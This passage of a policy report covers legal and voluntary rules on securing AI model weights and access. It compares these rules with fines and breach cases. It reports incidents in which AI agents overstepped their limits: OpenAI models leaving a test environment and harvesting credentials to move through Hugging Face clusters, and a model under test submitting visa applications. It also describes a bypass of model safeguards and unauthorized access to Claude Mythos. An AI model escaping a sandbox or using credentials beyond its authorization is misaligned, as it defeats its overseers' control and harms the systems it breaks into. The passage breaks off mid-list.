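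The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is much more specific. Signing it is voluntary, but Article 55 lets developers use it to demonstrate compliance. A signatory first defines which attackers its security should stop, including outsiders who don't work for a state and insiders. It then puts safeguards in place to meet that goal. Those on the code's list include:

- MFA, strong passwords and limits on sharing accounts and devices, to keep intruders off the company's network
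- a register of every device and location that stores the weights
- encryption of stored weights, and confidential computing to protect them while the model runs
- access to weights only for the people and software that need it, enforced with MFA and audited at least every six months
- background checks on people who have, or might obtain, access to the weights

The controls that RAND recommends come closest to having legal force in the code. The code's MFA provision is general, though, and a password plus a texted passcode counts as MFA. A signatory may also replace a listed safeguard with another that achieves the same objective. This helps a company that signs people in with one hardware-bound key and a fingerprint, but it also lets a company with a weaker system argue that its system achieves the objective.

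The code exempts a model from these security commitments if it is less capable than a model that anyone can already download. This makes sense, since a thief would gain little from stealing a model worse than a free one. However, the commitments can stop applying to a model as openly available models improve, even though its weights may still be commercially valuable.

Signatories to the European code are to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model within five days of becoming aware of it. Such breaches expressly include the copying of weights out of the company. The code requires a report even if nobody has been injured, so it would cover a theft that SB 53 would miss.

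Among major American developers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code when it opened for signature, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with Article 55 and show by other means that its protection is adequate.

Article 55 has applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission's powers to enforce it began a year later. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

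Article 15 applies instead to providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A chatbot isn't high-risk just because many people use it. High-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of cybersecurity and resist attempts by outsiders to alter how they work. The article lists attacks such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model fail. It doesn't prescribe a sign-in method, although an intruder with an administrator's password could alter a system more easily than one who had to poison its data.

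Under the original Act, Article 15 would apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest, with a later date for AI built into products such as machinery. The proposal did not change the start date of Article 55, so it gave the developers of the largest models no extra time to secure their weights.

Governments have also made broader diplomatic statements. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated November 10, begins with shared aims such as protecting citizens and encouraging safe adoption, and states that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone. Such a statement may help governments agree on rules later, but shared aims don't specify who may open a weights file.

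### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. Most of its firm deadlines are for federal agencies. Within 30 days, CISA was to issue binding directives and other guidance to better protect civilian government systems, and the Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse where government and industry could coordinate the search for software flaws.

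For AI developers, the order created a voluntary testing arrangement:

1. The government develops a classified test of models' hacking abilities.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose the partners that will receive early access.

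The order's only security conditions on the models cover the government's access, which must be subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. It doesn't require developers to protect their weights, use MFA or vet their staff. The conditions on government access matter because early access gives more people a way to reach a powerful model before anyone outside has tested its defenses. The order doesn't specify whether the government would receive the weights or connect to the model on the developer's own servers. Connecting to the developer's servers would be much safer because it wouldn't create another copy to guard.

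Developers can stay out of this arrangement without breaking any rule, and the order also rules out using it as the basis for a mandatory license or permit to release a model.

Agencies had 60 days, until August 1, to design the framework. On August 4, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft reviewed a draft in Washington. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework it reviewed today* (2026) reported that only the companies that might take part would learn the details. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) described the outcome of the meeting as a new voluntary framework.

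There is good reason to classify the hacking tests, since they could show attackers which abilities the government fears most. The need to keep the conditions for handling a model secret is less clear, since NIST publishes its security controls without revealing how any particular agency is set up. In a letter of September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies asked Trump to publish the framework and develop it transparently. While it remains secret, the public can't tell whether it requires phishing-resistant sign-in for the officials and partners who receive early access.

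The government acted much more forcefully ten days after the order. Mills reports that on June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a license before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving access to foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States. The department acted after learning of a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. On June 26 the department exempted about 100 trusted companies and federal agencies from the Mythos restriction, and on June 30 it lifted all the restrictions.

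Mills describes the letter as in effect an access rule that failed because the company couldn't apply it selectively. MFA would not have helped, since a second factor doesn't reveal anyone's nationality. Anthropic would have needed reliable nationality records for its staff and users, and software that checked them before granting access. FedRAMP already has cloud companies label foreign nationals among their users. Collecting the same information from everyone who uses a chatbot would be far more intrusive, and errors would shut out people who were entitled to access.

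### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a two-page document also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon, whose cloud data centers run other developers' models as well as their own, did not sign.

The accord sets out "four layers of controls and audits". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes them at length:

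1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". It also ensures that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work.
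4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these teams and oversees the repairs.

"Cybersecurity" here refers to a model's hacking skills, which a company should monitor along with what the model can do in other dangerous subjects, such as biological and chemical threats. A company could do this perfectly and still leave the model's weights on a badly protected server. The sentence about unintended access is also about models breaking out into other people's systems. None of the four layers mentions weights, sign-in, MFA or people breaking into the company's systems.

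A sandbox that stops a model from reaching the internet also makes it harder for an intruder to send weights out, and detailed logs can reveal misbehavior by employees as well as models. The accord might therefore improve weight security indirectly, but a company could satisfy its wording without changing how employees sign in.

In the third layer, an auditor checks whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", so the audit starts from controls the company has already chosen. If phishing-resistant sign-in isn't one of them, the auditor could give the company a good report without looking at its sign-in page.

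According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody had announced a way to enforce it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start.

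The original accord also had no dates. On December 3, after a meeting between the companies and the administration, the White House published the first deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them, with SpaceX in the place of xAI:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
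| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have independent directors meet as a committee and check progress |

The dates make it possible to check whether a company has kept its promises, which was impossible in September. Hiring an auditor by the end of December is easy to confirm. But the board meeting is only an aim, and the auditor has no deadline to finish, so a company could sign a contract on time and still have no assessment months later.

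The minimum standards due by January 31 are probably the most important item for access security. Each company writes its own, and the commitments don't specify whether "technical safety controls" include protection against theft. If the companies required phishing-resistant sign-in and two-person approval for access to weights, the accord would partly overlap with RAND's middle levels. They could also limit the standards to testing and monitoring models.

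### The October directive

Trump announced a federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that the task force did not include CISA. This omission is strange for access security, because FedRAMP tells cloud companies to follow CISA's guidance on phishing-resistant MFA. The June executive order had given CISA a role in designing the testing framework.

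The task force's first action was to tell AI companies to report any rogue behavior by their products and fix it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that the directive was triggered by an Anthropic incident in which a model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. Gold called the directive a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

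The directive is firmer than the accord, which included no duty to report to the government. But an order to report isn't a legal duty, and neither the accord nor Executive Order 14409 creates one. The directive also covers only some unauthorized access. It applies if a model steals a password and uses it to enter another company's system, because the model has clearly gone rogue, but not if a criminal steals an employee's password and copies the weights, because the model hasn't done anything.

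A theft of model weights that injures no one could therefore fall outside both SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident and the federal directive. Governments might then not learn that someone had stolen a copy of a model, even though they would learn that the model had filled in visa forms. A small change would close the gap, either by removing the injury condition from California's definition or by adding stolen weights to the directive.

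### Bills in Congress

The American AI Security Act would replace part of the voluntary federal approach with a legal requirement. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on September 18, 2026. According to Mills, developers would have to give the NSA full access to their most powerful models before release, so the agency could test whether the models help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

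The bill's tests, as Mills describes them, concern what a model can do after release. But a dangerous model can do harm earlier if someone steals it during training, when the NSA may not yet have seen it. The tests could still help protect weights indirectly. If they showed that a model was exceptionally good at hacking, the developer would learn, though late, that the model needed stronger protection.

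Compulsory testing would also create a new target for attackers. If "full access" includes the weights, the NSA would hold copies of every leading developer's most capable model, and one intrusion could expose them all. Testing each model on its developer's machines would avoid collecting the weights in one place, but the developer could then watch how the government tests it.

A companion bill from Gottheimer, the China FIREWALL Act, would bar federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models with downloadable weights, but it would not affect how American developers guard their own weights. Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP America AI Act, from March, would set liability standards and require outside audits, which could improve access security if the auditors had to check it. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have circulated a draft of a comprehensive federal framework, the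 Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

None of these proposals had reached a floor vote by late September. Trump still opposed federal legislation, according to Duball, and House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that advances in technology had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete. An American developer's legal duties to secure model weights therefore come mainly from state law, and from EU law if it sells in Europe.

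## How compliance is checked and failures are punished

Most laws and agreements on AI security rely on developers to describe their own safeguards. Their accuracy depends on how closely someone checks them and on the consequences of a false description. There is little experience with either in AI so far, but financial regulators, privacy regulators and insurers have dealt with missing MFA for years.

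### Six ways to check one rule

Suppose an AI developer has 200 administrator accounts and requires all administrators to use MFA. MFA is set up on 199 of the accounts. The last belongs to a contractor who left three years ago, and anyone with its password can still log in.

Outsiders can learn a company's rules from its published policy, but not whether anyone follows them. The policy becomes useful later if a regulator can enforce it against the company.

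An attestation is a signed statement that a company follows a rule. OpenAI has accepted attestations from organizations in its cyber program. The signer can be punished for lying, but probably relies on information from the same staff who may have overlooked an account. Some attestations are very inaccurate. In January 2021, the defense contractor MORSECORP reported a score of 104 on a US Defense Department security scale that runs from −203 to 110. According to the Justice Department, a consultant told the company in July 2022 that the correct score was −142. The company corrected it in June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena.

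An assessor for a certificate usually examines a sample. If the assessor picks 25 of the 200 accounts at random, the chance of including the forgotten one is 25/200, or 12.5%. If the sample comes from a list of current employees, the chance is zero. A certificate may also cover only part of a company. Advanced, a British software supplier to the National Health Service (NHS), held Cyber Essentials Plus, a government-backed certificate, for its corporate IT. According to the UK Information Commissioner's Office's *Penalty Notice* (2025), the certificate did not cover the separate health and care systems that an intruder broke into in 2022.

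An outside auditor can go further and compare every account on every system with the staff list. This would expose the contractor's account if its system is within the audit's scope. But the audit covers only a single day. Healthplex and Rocket Mortgage, which New York later fined, had gaps in MFA on their email after moving to new software, so even an accurate audit just before the move would soon have been out of date.

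In a hostile test, hired hackers try to break in. They don't depend on the company's own list of accounts, so they may find an account that everybody else forgot, but they may also get in another way and never try that account. A successful test helps only if the company acts on the results. Some of Advanced's tests had revealed weaknesses that the intruder later exploited.

Inspectors with continuing access can ask for the account list again next month and look at records the company didn't volunteer. New York's examiners learned of six break-ins at Rocket Mortgage only during an onsite examination in October 2021, according to LaMantia's *Rocket Mortgage agrees to pay New York $6.75M in cybersecurity penalties* (2026). The break-ins had begun in December 2019, nearly two years earlier. Permanent inspectors could act sooner, but at an AI developer they would be additional people with access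 to sensitive systems. They could also miss an account on a machine that nobody has listed.

The best way to check access to model weights is probably to compare account lists automatically every day and run regular hostile tests to find what the lists omit.

### Who does the checking

The companies in the September accord are to hire their own auditors, who therefore depend on them for future work. Government agencies don't have this conflict of interest, but they can have others. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under Executive Order 14409, the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it, with no outside check on its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers do the assessments, since they don't rely on developers' money. Government agencies would still make the final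 decision, as they do in FedRAMP. The extra step would take time, although the centers already have secure facilities and technical staff.

Independent experts may be harder to find than funding. Ziosi and colleagues argue that California needs to strengthen its system for assessing developers, but the field is small. Since working on their report, one author has moved to Anthropic, an adviser has moved to OpenAI, and another author has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' incident reports. Such moves are not improper, but they make it harder to find a qualified assessor with no ties to the companies.

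### What missing controls have cost

The table shows cases from outside AI, brought by regulators, prosecutors and an insurer. Most involve missing MFA.

| Company and enforcer | Missing control | Harm | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthplex, New York, 2025 | MFA on web email | Data of tens of thousands of people exposed | $2 million |
| Rocket Mortgage, New York, 2026 | MFA on some email accounts; prompt reporting | Intruders in employees' mailboxes | $2 million |
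| Mr. Cooper, New York, 2026 | Adequate MFA; an up-to-date risk assessment | Data of 14.7 million customers exposed | $4.75 million |
| Advanced, UK, 2025 | Complete MFA; vulnerability scanning; software updates | Data of 79,404 people stolen; health services disrupted | £3.08 million |
| Drizly, Federal Trade Commission, 2023 | MFA on a GitHub account | Data of about 2.5 million customers exposed | No fine, but a long-term order |
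| MORSECORP, Justice Department, 2025 | Many required security controls | None needed for the case | $4.6 million |
| International Control Services, its insurer, 2022 | MFA on servers | Ransomware attack | Its cyber insurance |

#### New York's financial regulator

The cybersecurity regulation of New York's Department of Financial Services, Part 500, dates from 2017 and covers banks, insurers and mortgage lenders. Since November 1, 2025, it has required MFA for all user access to all information systems, according to Mayer Brown's *NYDFS Releases and Revises Comprehensive Multi-Factor Authentication FAQs* (2026). Companies must certify their compliance every year by April 15, according to Cooley's *NYDFS Sharpens Its Focus on Multifactor Authentication* (2026). The department also conducts inspections and imposes penalties.

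At Mr. Cooper, a mortgage company that Rocket later bought, attackers phoned the IT help desk, posed as employees and obtained temporary passwords. Insurance Journal's *New York Fines Rocket Mortgage and Mr. Cooper $6.75M for Cybersecurity Violations* (2026) adds that the company had not completed a comprehensive risk assessment for almost four years. After obtaining the passwords, the attackers reached a remote-access tool that didn't require a second factor, according to Data Governance Signal's *NYDFS settles with Rocket Mortgage and Mr. Cooper for $6.75m*, a summary prepared with AI assistance.

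In three of the six break-ins that examiners uncovered at Rocket, a software migration had left the mailbox without MFA. In the other three, MFA was working, but employees approved the intruder's prompt. Complying with a rule that simply requires MFA would not have prevented those three, whereas with passkeys there would have been no prompt to approve. Rocket also reported seven incidents late, some of them more than a year after discovering them, although the regulation requires reporting within 72 hours.

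Healthplex, which manages dental insurance, failed to turn on MFA for web access to its email after a migration in 2021. Steptoe's *Three Key Takeaways from the NY DFS Healthplex Settlement* reports that the compromised mailbox contained more than 100,000 emails with sensitive information. The emails went back 12 years, according to *NYDFS secures $2 million cybersecurity settlement with Healthplex, Inc* (2025), so deleting old mail would also have reduced the damage. The $2 million settlement with the New York Department of Financial Services requires an independent audit of the company's MFA.

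Part 500 covers some problems that MFA for staff doesn't solve. In October 2025, eight car insurers agreed to pay more than $19 million over stolen driver's license numbers and other data, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Fines Auto Insurance Companies $19 Million Over Data Breaches* (2025). Orrick (2025) reports that the intruders used agents' portals and public insurance quote tools. MFA could help protect the portals, but not the public quote tools, because those have to serve people without accounts.

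#### The British fine

Advanced had MFA on the applications that held about 95% of the personal data in its health and care systems. On the evening of August 2, 2022, an intruder signed in to a different application with only a username and password. Within six hours, the intruder had gained administrator access, probably through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two years earlier. This gave the intruder access to everything, including the data behind MFA. The stolen files included instructions for getting into 890 people's homes. Some customers waited 284 days to get their software back.

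Advanced had developed and tested MFA for the exposed application in spring 2021 but didn't roll it out to everyone because it planned to replace the old products and thought customers would object. It pointed out that some users, such as part-time cleaners, had no work device for a second factor. This is a real difficulty, but the ICO noted that the data included vulnerable people's medical records and concluded that MFA would probably have prevented the theft.

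The ICO first proposed a fine of £6.09 million. It settled on £3.07 million after considering the company's arguments and taking off 20% for settling. Without that discount, the fine would have been about £3.85 million. Advanced was the first data processor, a company that handles personal data for others, to be fined by the ICO, according to Slaughter and May's *ICO ransomware fine cut from £6m to £3.07m for NHS SaaS provider*. The case is relevant to AI companies because they often process personal data for business customers.

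#### Orders, contracts and insurance

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. When a company first violates that broad rule, the FTC obtains an order that typically lasts 20 years, because it generally can't fine the company at that stage. The company risks penalties if it breaks the order.

The FTC's case against Drizly, an alcohol delivery service, closely resembles the forgotten-account example. According to the FTC's complaint, Drizly gave an executive access to its GitHub code for a one-day event in 2018 and never removed it. The executive's account had a reused password and no MFA. In 2020, an intruder got in and found credentials that led to the customer database. The FTC's order also applies to Drizly's chief executive personally, including at other businesses that handle consumers' data.

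A cloud service that fails FedRAMP's checks can lose federal customers, which gives companies a commercial reason to comply. In November 2025, the Defense Department began making security assessments a condition of new contracts. Contractors can assess themselves for some work but need an outside assessor for more sensitive work.

A contractor that knowingly misreports its security can also face a claim under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its losses. Prosecutors don't have to show that anyone broke in, so MORSECORP had to pay even though no breach was reported. Whistleblowers can receive a share of the money, which gives employees a reason to report a forgotten account if the company has certified that no such account exists.

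Insurers often ask about MFA on their application forms. In July 2022, Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. Travelers said the company had claimed to use MFA for administrator access but used it only for its firewall, leaving its servers exposed to ransomware. The two companies soon agreed to void the policy. Losing insurance after an attack can cost more than a fine, but this kind of check is weak because the insurer may discover a false answer only after the attack.

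### What AI developers risk

| Law | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
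| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | National authorities | The same for most security failures by large companies |

In California, if a developer's published framework promises MFA for every administrator, an administrator account that a contractor uses without MFA could cost the company up to $1 million. The law doesn't explain how to count violations, so a court might have to decide whether ten such accounts are one violation or ten.

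SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for the companies subject to its strictest duties, which apply only above $500 million in annual revenue. For them, it is less than 0.2% of revenue. New York fined Order Express, a small company, a much larger share of its revenue, at least about 3.3% according to Data Protection Report's *NYDFS levies $250,000 fine on licensee for inadequate cyber risk assessment* (2026). The same share of $500 million would be $16.5 million.

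The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's revenue. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of up to $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation. The Commission can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself and restrict its sale. These powers may matter more than the fine, because they let the Commission look for problems before an attack reveals them.

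No company appears to have been publicly penalized under any of these AI laws so far. Most of the enforcement powers are new or not yet in force, so the lack of penalties is little evidence of how well companies are complying.

### The FTC's demands to Anthropic and OpenAI

The most advanced known federal investigation of AI developers' safeguards relies on the FTC's general consumer protection powers. The agency began the investigation in summer 2026, and it became public in September amid scrutiny of previously undisclosed security incidents, according to Walker's *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026). In mid-October, the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.

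Each company received a 50-page demand for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On October 26, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). An FTC spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands but didn't name the companies.

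The FTC can request both marketing materials and internal records, then compare what the companies promised with what they did. If a company advertised strict access controls but left an administrator account without MFA, the agency could accuse it of deceiving customers. A company that had promised nothing could still face an unfairness claim, but the FTC would have to show that the weak security was likely to cause substantial harm to consumers. That might be difficult to show when model weights are stolen, since the theft could leave all customer data untouched.

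The demands are not findings of wrongdoing, and public descriptions don't specifically mention employee sign-in or access to weights. Anthropic has told investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. It has also warned that it expects disproportionate government scrutiny to continue. If companies believe that enforcement depends on politics, they will have less reason to think that better security would protect them from enforcement.

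### Whether fines improve security

The ICO's *Software provider fined £3m following 2022 ransomware attack* (2025) quotes the Information Commissioner calling the Advanced decision a "stark reminder" to other organizations. The president of the Identity Theft Resource Center, which helps victims of identity crime, told LaMantia that the Rocket settlement shows that New York's rules are strong. The settlement shows that the state can collect a penalty, but it doesn't show that other companies improved their security as a result.

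These cases can't settle whether penalties improve security. Part 500 was already in place when Rocket and Healthplex left mailboxes without MFA, so the threat of a fine didn't prevent those gaps. But companies that turned on MFA because of the rule, and avoided a breach, don't appear in any list of penalties. It is also hard to tell whether a fine caused the improvements that followed it. Advanced hired a new security chief and rebuilt its systems after the attack, and it might have done so without a penalty.

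There is some better evidence on disclosure. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) compared US states before and after they required companies to tell people about breaches. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6%. This modestly supports California's approach of making companies publish information. However, the reduction may have come from customers protecting themselves after a warning, for example by freezing their credit, and customers can't do anything similar if model weights are stolen.

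Fines may have little effect on their own because the expected fine can be smaller than the savings from not complying. Suppose a company saves $100,000 a year by leaving an awkward old system without MFA, and each year there is a 1% chance of a breach that leads to a $2 million fine. The expected fine is $20,000 a year, so leaving the gap is cheaper. For compliance to be cheaper, the fine would have to exceed $10 million, or inspectors would have to raise the chance of a penalty above 5%. A breach also has other costs, such as lost customers, which may matter more than the fine.

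Some penalties are small compared with the number of people affected. In November 2026, a company that had failed to protect medical data agreed to pay $300,000, or about seven cents for each of the 4.2 million New York residents whose files criminals had accessed, according to Ledda's *Company that failed to protect medical data agrees to $300,000 penalty* (2026). Penalties also take a long time. The ICO fined Advanced more than two and a half years after the attack, and Rocket settled five years after the examination that exposed its unreported break-ins. An AI developer could release several generations of models in that time.

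Another objection is that audits and fines reward paperwork. Lee's *California penalizes Academy Mortgage over 2023 data breach* (2026) reports that the company agreed in August 2026 to pay $825,000 to settle with California's financial regulator over a 2023 ransomware attack, and that the regulator criticized its directors for failing to oversee operations and conduct audits. Goodwin's *California Consent Order Highlights Cybersecurity Documentation and Vendor Oversight Risks* (2026) concludes that a company's ability to document how it manages security may matter as much as the controls themselves. A company could respond by hiring people to write policies when it needs engineers to close accounts.

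But some records are part of security. Advanced had no accurate record of its updates, so it couldn't tell whether it had fixed the flaw that the intruder probably used. A company that doesn't keep a list of its administrator accounts will struggle to find the one without MFA. The objection is much stronger against documents that nobody compares with the systems themselves, such as a policy that declares MFA compulsory.

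Under New York's latest settlements, Rocket and Mr. Cooper must audit their multi-factor authentication within 90 days and report the results to the regulator, according to Data Governance Signal. For a large AI developer, such an order could do more good than a $1 million fine, as long as the auditors do their own search for accounts instead of relying on the company's list.

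## Attacks on AI companies compared with the required controls

New York's fines for missing MFA mostly followed break-ins through employees' accounts. In the best-documented attacks on AI companies, the intruders mainly used credentials belonging to programs, which have no second factor.

For each attack, this section covers what credential or permission let the intruder in, which baseline listed a control against it, whether that control was in force, and whether it would have stopped the attack. The comparison mostly uses NIST's SP 800-53 catalog, which is binding on federal agencies, so the attacked company was not necessarily required to have the controls it lists.

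### Hugging Face Spaces, 2024

Hugging Face hosts AI models, datasets and "Spaces", which are applications that users build and share. Spaces often need API keys or access tokens, and the platform stores these secrets. In May 2024, Hugging Face said in its *Space secrets leak disclosure* (2024) that it had detected unauthorized access to the Spaces platform and suspected that the intruder had read some of the secrets. The company revoked some of the exposed tokens and advised users to replace their keys.

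Hugging Face did not disclose how the intruder got in or how many users had lost secrets, according to BeyondMachines' *Hugging Face AI platform reports breach of authentication secrets*. The repairs suggest some of what had been missing. Hugging Face abolished organization-wide tokens, which made activity easier to trace. It put Spaces secrets under a key management service and planned to replace its older read and write tokens with fine-grained ones that grant less access.

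NIST's catalog already included the principles behind these repairs, such as least privilege and cryptographic key management. Applying them would have made a stolen token less useful. People outside the company don't know how the intrusion happened, so they can't tell whether these measures would have prevented the theft.

### The LiteLLM compromise and Mercor

The March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects programs to AI services such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, began with a compromised security scanner. LiteLLM's developers used the scanner, Trivy, to look for flaws in their code. They had not pinned it to one known version, so their build system downloaded a copy that attackers had tampered with.

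Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, name two further causes in *Security Townhall Updates*. Every step of the build shared one environment, and the credentials for publishing new versions were stored there as long-lived secrets. The scanner could read these credentials, though it did not need them. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*, it copied the token for publishing to PyPI, the public registry from which developers install Python packages.

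LiteLLM's first advisory, *Security Update* (2026), had named a compromised maintainer account as the suspected cause. Whether the attacker used an account or a publishing token matters because MFA protects a maintainer's sign-in but not a token.

On March 24, the attackers used the token to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which stayed available for about 40 minutes. The added code searched each computer for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to the attackers. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), a machine-written summary, puts the number of exposed organizations at more than 2,500.

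The central mistake falls under least privilege (AC-6), a control in NIST's moderate baseline. By LiteLLM's own account, the control was not in place, because a scanner could read credentials meant for a different step. Confining the scanner to its own environment would have kept the publishing token out of its reach, so the control would almost certainly have stopped the attack at this point.

FedRAMP also requires IA-5(7), an enhancement that NIST's three baselines leave out, which forbids unencrypted long-lived credentials in applications or other static storage. It applies less directly to this case because a build service may store a secret encrypted and decrypt it only while a job runs, and a malicious program inside the job can still read it.

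LiteLLM has since divided its build system into isolated parts and begun moving to short-lived publishing credentials, an approach similar to workload identity. It released the first version from the new system six days after the attack.

Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* (2026) reports an allegation that fake security credentials from one of LiteLLM's own suppliers, apparently compliance certificates, caused its breach. LiteLLM's account of the scanner is enough to explain the theft. A worthless certificate could explain only why nobody noticed the missing controls.

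One of the victims was Mercor, a startup valued at $10 billion that recruits specialists to produce training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mercor said it was "one of thousands of companies" hit through LiteLLM (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The extortion gang Lapsus$ then claimed to hold Mercor's data. Nolan reports a claim of up to four terabytes, including source code and database records, while Smalley reports hundreds of gigabytes (*Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*).

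Mercor did not answer either reporter's questions about the gang. Its early statements therefore establish that the attack began with the malicious package, but not which credential the attackers used to access the company's data.

NIST's moderate baseline does address that first step by requiring organizations to run only software they have approved. If Mercor had applied this rule to individual package versions, the malicious ones would not have run. LiteLLM confirms that its official server image was not affected because it pins the versions of the packages it uses. It is not known whether Mercor had such a rule.

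A simpler defense is to wait before installing new versions. A company that waited one day would never have received code that PyPI removed within 40 minutes. But waiting also delays urgent security fixes, like the one Advanced had probably missed. A sensible rule would delay routine updates and let security fixes through after a quick check.

### Claude Mythos Preview

*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's report that members of a private Discord group began using Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos Preview on the day the company announced it. One member worked for a contractor and already had some access. The group reportedly guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had stolen from Mercor.

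The contractor's access was genuine, so this looks like a failure of authorization. Shane Fry, the technology chief of the security company RunSafe, told Underhill that the users reportedly got in just by changing a model name (Underhill, 2026, *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*). If that is right, the system accepted a valid credential without checking whether it covered that model.

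All three NIST baselines include access enforcement (control AC-3), which requires a system to apply the permissions that the organization has approved. Some form of this control must have existed, since Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies, but it evidently failed in the contractor's environment. Checking each request against a list of approved accounts would probably have stopped the group, even if the model's name and location had been widely known.

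Underhill recommends phishing-resistant MFA, narrower permissions and access that expires. Phishing-resistant MFA would not have stopped a contractor who signed in with their own key. It might have made the access harder to share with the rest of the group, but that depends on how they shared it, which is not public. The other two measures are more relevant to this case.

The evidence is second-hand. Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, while Anthropic said only that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment. David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, thought a leak was inevitable because thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. He also inferred that China must already have the model, but his only evidence was how easily the Discord group had succeeded.

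### A weekend inside Hugging Face

Hugging Face suffered a second, much better documented intrusion in July 2026. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, the company knew that an automated agent had attacked it but did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the intruders were its own models, which had left a test environment.

The attack began with a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's servers process the datasets that users upload, and two faults let this one run code on a processing machine. The intruder then took control of the underlying server, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and used them over a weekend to move through several internal clusters (groups of servers that work as one system). The logs contained more than 17,000 events.

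OpenAI at first described a different way in, through stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Both accounts may be correct. Akeyless, which sells credential-management software, says one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public web and another discovered the dataset route.

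On July 27 the company published a longer report, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its summary, which Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduces, counts about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) goes through the report step by step and finds that the agent never had to defeat an authentication control. It gained nearly all of its access by reading credentials that were already stored on systems it had reached:

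- a permanent database password, which it used six minutes after taking over a server
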